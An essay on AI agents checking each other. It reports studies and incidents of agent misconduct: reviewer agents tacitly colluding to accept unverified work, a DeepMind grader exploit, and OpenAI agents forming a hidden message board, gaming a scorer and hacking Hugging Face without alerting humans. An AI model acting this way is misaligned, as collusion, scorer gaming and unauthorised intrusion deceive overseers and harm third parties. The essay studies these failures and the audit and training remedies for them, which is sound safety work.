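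In each round, the two agents receive separate tasks, such as checking whether a Python function has a bug. Each agent solves its own task, exchanges messages with the other, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log, which records everything that agent did with its tools. The messages in one round can hold about 1,000 characters, while a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The agents can never send a complete log, so an agent that follows the rule must reject everything.

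The agents' instructions also tell them to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without the log earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1−p). In the rerun, the agents solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. After each round, the agents learn which verdicts were wrong and write private notes for later rounds, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that accepting would have earned the points.

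Agents usually rejected each other's work at first, but in 93.6% of the runs across ten models they came to accept it without the log. Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper, reports that both agents did so in 66% of all rounds. This rate varied widely between models. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, it was 14% for pairs of Gemma 4 31B and 85% for pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at the tasks, but in its pairs both agents accepted in 82% of rounds.

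The models also came to break the rule in different ways. According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent more often tried accepting and the other followed once it saw the reward. In 68% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided, without discussing it, that they could ignore the rule, so a company monitoring their messages for a deal would have found nothing.

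The two agents coordinate without communicating. Each gains by accepting whatever the other does, so neither needs to expect leniency from the other, as it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Two copies that receive the same feedback learn the same lesson from it.

The agents' approvals no longer depended on the quality of the work. The figures from the rerun imply that the agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces (81%) and 124 of 174 sound ones (71%). Accepting could still be a sensible response to a rule that nobody can satisfy, since the work was usually correct.

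Luo and colleagues list the original results model by model, which implies that both agents in a pair had the same weights. The two agents certainly had the same weights in their own rerun. The agents had different tasks of the same kind, and each had a stake in the other's verdict because the reward went to both.

### What keeps the habit going

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a shorter version of this game to test ways to stop agents from approving each other's work once they had begun. Pairs of copies played until both had accepted in two rounds. Cahyono then saved their memories and resumed each game several times from the same point, changing one thing each time. The study used 15 saved games for each of three models.

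Telling the agents that rewards had ended did little to stop them from accepting without the log. Both agents in a pair still did so in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never received a reward never did. A 10-point penalty for each such acceptance, with a message naming the violation, reduced the rate to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 86% for Gemini and 82% for DeepSeek.

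Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every game. This supports starting each review without memory of earlier ones, as does the theory of returned favours. When only part of the memory was deleted, such as past messages or private notes, the behaviour continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

The other remedy that worked was letting the agents send complete logs. Agents that had been accepting everything began to read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had made faulty. A company whose reviewers approve work without the required evidence should first check that they can get that evidence.

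### Training agents to keep the rule

Wiping memory is a problem for agents on long projects, which need to remember what they have done. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model, Qwen3.6-27B, to follow the rule with its memory intact.

An obvious approach is to reward correct verdicts in training and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ points. For an agent without the log, accepting has an expected value of p − (1−p)(1+λ), and rejecting has one of (1−p) − p. Rejecting is better only if:

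λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty has to exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, and 36 points when 95% is correct. So a penalty that works for today's agents would become too small as they improved.

The training method, PROVE, bases an agent's reward on whether it has evidence. An agent that has received the complete log gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log gets nothing for rejecting and loses 1 point for accepting, even if the work is correct, so rejecting is always better, however often the other agent is right. Luo and colleagues also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. Without this reward, the agents became worse at the tasks.

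After 192 training games of six rounds each, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of rounds, down from 65%. They still solved about 87% of their tasks. When they rejected, they were still told they had been wrong, but they rarely changed their verdicts in response. When they received a complete log, they accepted as often as before training.

The trained model also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was an untrained copy of the original model. It did so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer with the same kind of partner. The trained model and its partner have nearly the same origin, since training changed only a small set of added weights. A company could therefore make a reviewer behave differently from the author without buying a different model, though this would not supply knowledge that both lack.

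The evidence for PROVE comes from one game, one base model and ten test sequences. The training also needs a program that can check whether the evidence has arrived, which is easy when the evidence is a log or a passing test, but harder when the reviewer must judge whether an explanation is good enough. Even when the agents could send complete logs, the trained model accepted without a complete log in 21% of its verdicts by the more lenient of two counts, down from 35%.

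### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of cooperation among instances happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

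About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most therefore had the same weights, and all had the same developer. Their tasks differed, although some agents met others with an identical task.

An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to complete in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and a general method would have helped all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

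Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour of the attack. Agents could have more than one reason: 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. These classifications suggest that most agents joined at least partly for their own benefit, though the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

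Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could help the others understand the scorer. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and went ahead.

In terms of the model in which a reviewer cares about the author, these agents behaved as if they cared somewhat about each other's results. Shared weights need not be the cause. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took on each other's requests. The agents wrote of their "peers" and "the collective", but these terms don't show whether they would have treated another developer's agents differently.

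### How few refused

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another took part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. Although the second agent would not deceive a person, it was willing to break into a company's servers and had found the credentials that started the attack.

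No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board, treating the other agents as the authority.

More than 90% of the agents joined, but they read each other's messages before deciding, and one gave "peers doing it" as part of its reason to continue. A single coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents' choices were correlated partly because they influenced each other, and we can't determine from the incident how much they would have agreed if each had decided alone.

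The agents on the board were also an unusual group. Most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and tens of thousands of other agents never took part, so we can't infer that 90% of all copies of the model would have joined.

The agents also did not always cooperate well. Some ignored requests to wait, and one posted under another agent's name by mistake. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Anthropic has also observed that agents work well with other agents they can use like tools, but have trouble when they must treat them as long-lived peers with their own goals.

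Even so, the group did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have done, however long it ran. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group can have dangerous capabilities that no member has, and can be harder to monitor or correct than any one of them. A company that tests only one copy may therefore learn little about what many copies will do together.

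Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that in an earlier incident, in mid-June, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to look up information on the web separately, but they used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The agents apparently shared a developer and a type of task, but Clark does not say whether they had the same weights.

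### A hundred copies that disagreed

Copies in a Google DeepMind experiment behaved much less alike. DeepMind gave 100 instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared list of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a formal language that lets a program check each proof. The instances had the same weights and developer, but each had its own mathematical persona. Their instructions forbade cheating. The instances could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a library of every proof the grader had accepted.

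After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes, as other agents copied the trick from the library.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick without hesitation | 9% |
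| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and tried to expose or stop it | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The 5% who changed their minds had two main reasons. They saw the grader accept false proofs without consequence, so the warning against cheating looked like a bluff. Honest agents also lost problems they were still working on, because each problem went to whoever submitted a proof first. A cheat had nothing to gain from another agent's success. The trick spread through imitation and competition, which required neither a deal between agents nor concern for other copies.

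The agents that objected were just as active. One examined the library, worked out what had happened and warned three others. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Some agents submitted false proofs but also told the organisers how to fix the grader.

Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 24 (63%) opposed it and 14 (37%) used it, so having the same weights didn't force them to make the same choice. But this doesn't show that they chose independently. Perhaps each agent that noticed had a 37% chance of cheating, whatever the others did. Or perhaps the result depended on a few early events, and hardly any of them would have cheated if the agent that found the flaw had reported it.

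Repeated runs could distinguish these explanations. If 38 agents each had an independent 37% chance of cheating, the number of cheaters would usually fall between 8 and 20. If early events mattered more, some runs would have hardly any cheaters and others many. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but without the number of cheaters in each run, we can't tell which explanation is better.

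Disagreement among copies also helps only if the system acts on it. If each of the 38 copies had an independent 37% chance of cheating, almost certainly at least one would cheat and at least one would object. In this experiment, a single cheat was enough to spread the trick, because the library automatically published every accepted proof. The objections went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run. If the first bug report had paused the grader, the objectors could have stopped the cheating.

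Having a place to send complaints may also help explain why so many of DeepMind's agents objected while none of OpenAI's alerted a human. But the two labs ran different models on different tasks, and OpenAI's message board attracted agents that were already trying to cheat. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

DeepMind's researchers argue more broadly that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", and that developers should provide monitored ones, according to the Indian Express. The open library let honest agents discover the fraud, but the fraud also spread through it. A company can instead give every reviewer a monitored channel to a person and still keep the reviewers apart.

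### Comparing copies with other partners

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that AI models inflated their reviews of other models facing shutdown. Inflated reviews protect the model under review, but shared origin may not be why reviewers inflate them. To show that it is, a study would have to find that reviewers inflate their reviews more for a copy of themselves than for an equally good model from another developer. It would also have to rule out a general reluctance to give harmful verdicts, for example by having the same reviewer assess a person who is about to lose a job.

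Nobody repeated the tasks from the OpenAI incidents or the DeepMind experiment with agents of mixed origin. Cahyono comes closest to such a comparison. Cahyono took pairs of agents that had been approving each other's work and, with rewards still on, replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of the game. The pair returned to the habit within five rounds in 77% of runs when the newcomer came from a different model, and in an average of 79% across the three models when it was a copy. Replacing an agent with another developer's model was therefore no better than replacing it with a fresh copy.

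Cahyono also ran pairs in which both agents started without memory. The table shows how often each model accepted the other agent's work without the complete log.

| Reviewer | Partner: GPT-6-Luna | Partner: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Partner: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 31% | 40% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 44% | 22% |

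Averaged over the three models, reviewers accepted 44% of the time when their partner was a copy of themselves and 48% when it was a different model. Acceptance depended far more on which model was reviewing. DeepSeek accepted about three-quarters of the time with any partner, and the other two models accepted more often when their partner was DeepSeek. Gemini accepted less often with a copy of itself than with either of the other models.

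This is weak evidence that copies are no more lenient with each other than with other models. Each pairing had only 15 runs, all in one game. The agents knew each other as Alice and Bob, so they may not have realised when a partner was a copy. Accepting also benefited an agent whatever its partner did, so the agents had little reason to consider who the partner was.

Shared origin is more likely to matter when agents succeed only by making the same choice. Cahyono cites work by Aharon and colleagues, who found that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they can't communicate. That could help two reviewers both settle on leniency when each would be lenient only if it expected the other to be.

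A direct test would therefore use a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma between reviewers. Researchers would take two equally capable models and pair each with a copy of itself and with the other model, keeping the tasks and rewards the same. They would also vary what the agents are told about their partners, since Chae and colleagues found that labels changed scores even when they were false. If copies cooperated more only when they knew they were copies, the company could prevent much of this extra cooperation by hiding the author's identity. If copies cooperated more even without knowing, the company would have to change the rewards or use a different model.

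The researchers should measure whether each model becomes more lenient when its partner is a copy. If they only counted the games in which both partners were lenient, copies could appear to cooperate much more than mixed pairs even if no agent considered who its partner was. Suppose one model is lenient 90% of the time and the other 30%, whoever their partners are. Two copies of the first are both lenient in 81% of games and two copies of the second in 9%, an average of 45%. In mixed pairs, both are lenient in only 27% of games.

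## When one principal controls both sides of the check

If one company controls every copy, their checks on one another can be worthless even if the copies never cooperate and their mistakes are independent. In the login case, the same company chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions, decides what it sees and receives its report. This is usually harmless, because a company reviewing its own code wants to find the bugs. It becomes a problem when the check is meant for someone else, such as a customer, a regulator or the public, or when a bad report would make a manager miss a deadline.

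### How a company can weaken an honest reviewer

A company can try out several reviewers and keep the one that raises the fewest objections. The number of objections doesn't show whether that reviewer is the best at avoiding false alarms or just notices the fewest problems.

Instructions can weaken a reviewer without anyone intending it. Suppose the engineers get tired of the reviewer's repeated questions about time zones in the login code. They add a line to its prompt telling it to ignore time handling, and the library bug gets through review. A company hears about every false alarm, because each one annoys an engineer, but it hears about a missed bug only if the bug later causes trouble. Its adjustments therefore tend to make the reviewer flag fewer problems.

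Retraining can have the same effect, and an outsider who reads the prompt won't see it. If a company trains the reviewer on engineers' ratings of its reports, and the engineers give low ratings to reports that delay a release, the reviewer learns to find fewer problems.

The company also selects the evidence reviewers see. Dietrich and List showed that even an ideal reader can't correct for misleading evidence, so a company that supplies its own summary instead of the full log limits what any reviewer can find.

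The company can also withhold reports. Suppose a reviewer notices a fault 80% of the time, and the company runs it five times but files only the most favourable report. If the runs are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses the fault. With ten runs, the chance rises to 89%. Statistical independence makes a panel more valuable when every report counts, but here it helps the company hide the fault. If the runs always agreed, the chance of getting a report that misses the fault would stay at 20%.

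Companies could always look for a more agreeable human auditor, but each attempt took weeks and left behind a person who knew about the earlier report. Running a model again costs little and leaves no such person behind. A clean report from an AI reviewer therefore means little to an outsider who doesn't know how many times the company ran the review. The company could fix this by filing every report, along with a record of runs that the company can't edit.

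### Rules that separate the checker from the checked

IEEE 1012 addresses several of these powers. Its technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence puts them in a separate organisation, which decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence places their budget outside the developers' control, so the developers can't end an unwelcome investigation by cutting off its funding.

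These rules separate the checkers from the development team, but both may still work for the same customer or parent company. This separation is enough if the parent wants to find the faults, but it gives the public less protection if the parent would rather not know about them or would rather keep them secret.

American accounting rules must deal with this second situation because outside investors rely on a company's accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, asks whether an auditor has interests that conflict with the job, audits its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as the client's advocate. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of directors who are independent of management hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The act bans the auditor from also keeping the client's books and requires the partner in charge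 to change after five years. Company officers who deliberately mislead the auditor break the law.

The audited company still pays for the audit. The rules are meant to stop its managers from using the payment to influence the auditor's conclusions, and a public board also inspects the auditing firms.

A copy that follows management's instructions when reviewing its own model's work would do badly on at least two of the Commission's questions. The rule against auditing your own work is especially relevant to copies. An accountant who audits books they kept is checking entries that seemed right to them when they made them, and a model reviewing code it would have written itself is in much the same position.

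### People who could refuse

Leaders have usually needed many people to carry out a large undertaking, which gives those people the power to block it, as soldiers and officials can block a coup. For example, a company that wants to hide a dangerous defect needs its engineers to keep quiet, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell someone outside the company.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, because a leader would no longer need people to cooperate once AI systems can do their work. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader rather than to the law, secret loyalties trained into a model, and a small group gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems.

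Suppose a scheme needs a hundred people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that all hundred keep quiet is only 13%. If they are replaced with a hundred copies that share one disposition, and there is a 2% chance that this disposition is to expose such schemes, the chance that the scheme stays secret rises to 98%. Real people don't decide independently either. They watch each other and fear punishment, and many have carried out terrible orders, so the 13% is too low. But the leader of a human organisation still has to worry about the few who might refuse or expose the scheme.

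Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as some of the "many hands" and tells it to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. If the training works, a leader can't replace a copy that refuses with a more willing one.

But Anthropic trains the model and can retrain it. Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, but even then it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist retraining or shutdown. This is sensible because training sometimes goes wrong, and a model with faulty judgment would be dangerous if it resisted correction. It also means that the copies' refusal lasts only as long as the people who control training allow. A developer can change what the next copy is willing to do, while a general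 who dismisses a soldier for refusing still has to find a willing replacement.

A developer may not even need to retrain the model. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that Wijk and colleagues call "rail-free", and also let them use the model without the classifiers that block requests about hacking. Although the investigators needed both for legitimate work, the episode shows that a developer can exempt chosen users from a model's public restrictions.

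Trained refusal can therefore add to human checks but can't replace them. It is much stronger if changing the model requires several people's approval and leaves a record that others can inspect. Anthropic says in the constitution that it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers also have models audited for hidden loyalties. Copies of the suspect model would be poor auditors because they would share any hidden loyalty it had.

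### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it needs no person. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

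Anthropic controlled every stage of its measurement of Claude's role in its AI R&D. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's model did the work and its models rated it, with evidence from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

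Small errors by the rater could matter, because most of the work sits just below the AL4 threshold and telling "close direction" from "supervision" takes judgment. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the rater wrongly moves one in ten pieces of AL3 work up to AL4. The true AL4 share would then be about 19%, not the measured 26%. A rater that was too strict would make the AL4 share look too low.

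The rise since February is harder to attribute to a generous rater. A rater equally generous in both months would also have inflated the February figure, which was under 1%. Generosity could account for most of the rise only if the rater had become more generous, or if much more of the work had moved close to the threshold. In the second case, Claude's role would still have grown, though by less than the index indicates.

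Anthropic might want the number to err in either direction. A high figure would advertise Claude and support the company's argument that the public needs more information about AI progress, while a low one would reassure people who fear that humans are losing control of the work. Outside readers shouldn't have to guess at the company's motives. Independent raters could draw and rate a random sample of the records. If each record counted equally, 400 would be enough to estimate the AL4 share to within about four percentage points.

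Anthropic published monitoring figures alongside the index. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. A second system examines the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that people see roughly one transcript in one to two million. These people can judge the cases the automated systems rank highest, but they can't tell from those cases what the systems missed. To find that out, they would need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

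### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The money is probably the least important part of the arrangement. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so the credits came to less than 1% of that. METR depends much more on access, which only the companies can give.

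OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The dates also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. IEEE 1012 would let the checkers decide which parts of a system to examine, but here the company under review had a large say.

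The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. The table compares the access METR asked for, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access Wijk and colleagues received.

| Access METR wanted | Access the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents), but not the internal model behind about 95% |
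| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
| For deeper study, remove parts of the training data and observe the effect | Also out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it also kept outsiders from testing what the model would do in other circumstances. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though it also saw value in a narrower initial one.

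OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The report begins with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore tell that something important may be missing, and sometimes what kind of information it is, but they can't judge for themselves how much it matters.

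OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say their judgment calls on drafting, editing and redaction were affected by concern that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it shows how a company can influence an investigator without paying anything. Only a few companies have frontier models to investigate, so an investigator who loses access to one can't replace it as easily as an accountant can replace a client.

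Critics argue that such a report should not be called independent. They say OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation while controlling its dates, its questions and what the investigators could publish. Some argue that the investigators should have refused to take part unless they could study how the agents began to cooperate. Even some of these critics praise the investigators' work and object instead to OpenAI's terms.

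Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It also twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion, and the later, much larger set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, so on this point, at least, they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word.

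The terms were also better than those METR once had. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and should not count as an audit. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In 2026, the public learned from outsiders how the agents had organised the attack, why many of them joined it, and which questions the investigators couldn't pursue. But refusing might have pressured OpenAI to offer better terms, so whether taking part was right depends on what OpenAI would have conceded.

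### Investigating a model with the same model

The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and couldn't read them all themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. Some of the agents under investigation were instances of the same model.

Wijk and colleagues describe this as a limitation for three reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also "cannot rule out" that it lied or deliberately gave a misleading account. They noticed no specific lie, but are not confident they would have detected one. They add that reading about agents cooperating against their instructions could have made the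 analysts more inclined to do the same.

An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The GPT-5.6 Sol instance that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the behaviour, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the seriousness, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The analysts may have lacked judgment, sympathised with the agent or tried to protect it, and it is hard to tell which because all three would produce a summary like this.

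OpenAI also controlled how much analysis the investigators could do. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third. Without the increases, they would have had to read less or take longer. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so the realistic alternatives were to use a different model or take more time.

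A model from another developer would have had less reason to protect OpenAI's agents, if such protection was a problem at all, and would have made somewhat different mistakes, but using it could have meant sending confidential transcripts to a rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own premises would have avoided this, though it might have been less capable. Even a small second analysis could have been useful, because the investigators would have known to read the transcript themselves wherever the two models described an episode differently.

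### Outside evaluators, pledges and laws

Anthropic plans a more lasting arrangement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to employees' to its systems, data and internal processes. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, which could include the automation index.

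People who work inside a company for months can ask for records that a visitor wouldn't know existed. Shorter stays have already produced unwelcome findings. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks testing the company's systems for monitoring its agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and METR published accounts of both exercises.

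But the embedded evaluators' access would depend on Anthropic's promise. Anthropic could withdraw its invitation, and an evaluator who was refused access would have no law to rely on. Employee-like access also differs from an auditor's powers, since companies restrict what their employees may see and publish. The evaluators will be more independent if their organisations choose and pay them, and if they can publish a disagreement without the company's approval.

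Evaluators will probably need AI to read the records of 30,000 agents working at once. If they use Claude, Anthropic will have trained both the agents and the evaluators' assistants, and the evaluators will face the same doubts as the investigators at OpenAI. Access to the company's data won't remove those doubts unless the evaluators can also choose which model they use.

Regular outside reviews of a company's written claims are easier to arrange. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic planned to revise the public report afterwards. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinion, so readers can see what the reviewer thought before the company made its corrections. For another report that year, on four developers,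 METR first gave each company a private version, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could use publicly.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also act as an audit committee, since it may request an external review of the risk reports. It had not done so when the August 2026 report came out, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has since reviewed two sections of that report. A review commissioned by the Trust would still have an advantage, because the managers who wrote the report would not have chosen the reviewer.

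The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that refused to give its auditor a document would break a promise, but the auditor would have no legal way to obtain it. A financial audit differs mainly in that the company can't simply drop the auditor to avoid difficult questions.

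Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argue that companies will set a safe pace on their own, as Ghaffary reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic supported these laws but now says that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments must do more. Under a disclosure law, a company reports on its own conduct, so the law works best when someone else has the power to check the report.

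A law that requires audits must also specify who chooses the auditor. If a state keeps a register of qualified auditors and lets companies pick from it, the most lenient auditors will tend to get the most business, even if the state removes those who do poor work. The state could instead assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee that every developer contributes to, so that no auditor gains by pleasing a particular company. It would also need to give auditors the right to demand records and to run the models themselves.

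Under such a law, every auditor could still use the same model to read the evidence. Accounting rules cover whether auditors have money in the client or have worked for it. Rules for auditing AI developers would also need to cover which model the auditor used, who trained it, and whether the company under audit could change it or cut off access to it during the audit.

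## Voting rules when one party can create the voters

A company that controls its reviewers can also decide how many of them vote. Packing a human committee takes time because the company has to find, persuade and pay each new member. An AI developer can start another instance in seconds, and if every instance has a vote, the developer gains a vote each time.

A party that can create voters can control the outcome of a vote even if the instances never make mistakes. Suppose three developers run agents on a shared platform, and the agents vote on how to divide the platform's costs among them. No option is best for all three developers, and each agent votes for the one it knows is best for its own. If the first developer runs 60 agents and the others run 20 each, the first wins every vote. This result does not depend on correlated errors, which make a majority of copies less accurate than it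 looks.

The platform could instead give each developer one vote, so that the two smaller ones can outvote the first. But the first developer could then sell its model under three brand names and register each brand as a separate developer.

| Counting rule | First developer | Second | Third | Can the first win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 60 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| One vote per developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
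| One vote per registered developer, after the first splits into three brands | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

### Sybil attacks

Computer scientists encountered this problem in networks that store data on strangers' machines. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine can't destroy it, but this fails if those machines are actually one machine using different names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this trick and showed how hard it is to prevent. A computer that deals with others only through messages can't determine how many separate parties are behind the identities it encounters.

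One defence is to make each identity use resources, such as by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. The network must also test everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can reuse one machine to solve puzzle after puzzle and collect as many identities as it likes. On the shared platform, even a perfect test of this kind would give out votes in proportion to computing power. If the first developer has three times as much as each of its rivals, it gets three votes for each rival's one and wins again.

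Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If the platform admits any developer that three members recommend, the first developer can use its three brands to admit as many more as it wants.

Douceur concludes that a large network can't reliably prevent these attacks unless a trusted authority connects identities to real participants. Designers may rely on such an authority without thinking about it. One storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. Douceur warns that a proposed privacy feature, unrelated to storage, would have weakened that protection.

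### How little a vote can decide when votes are free

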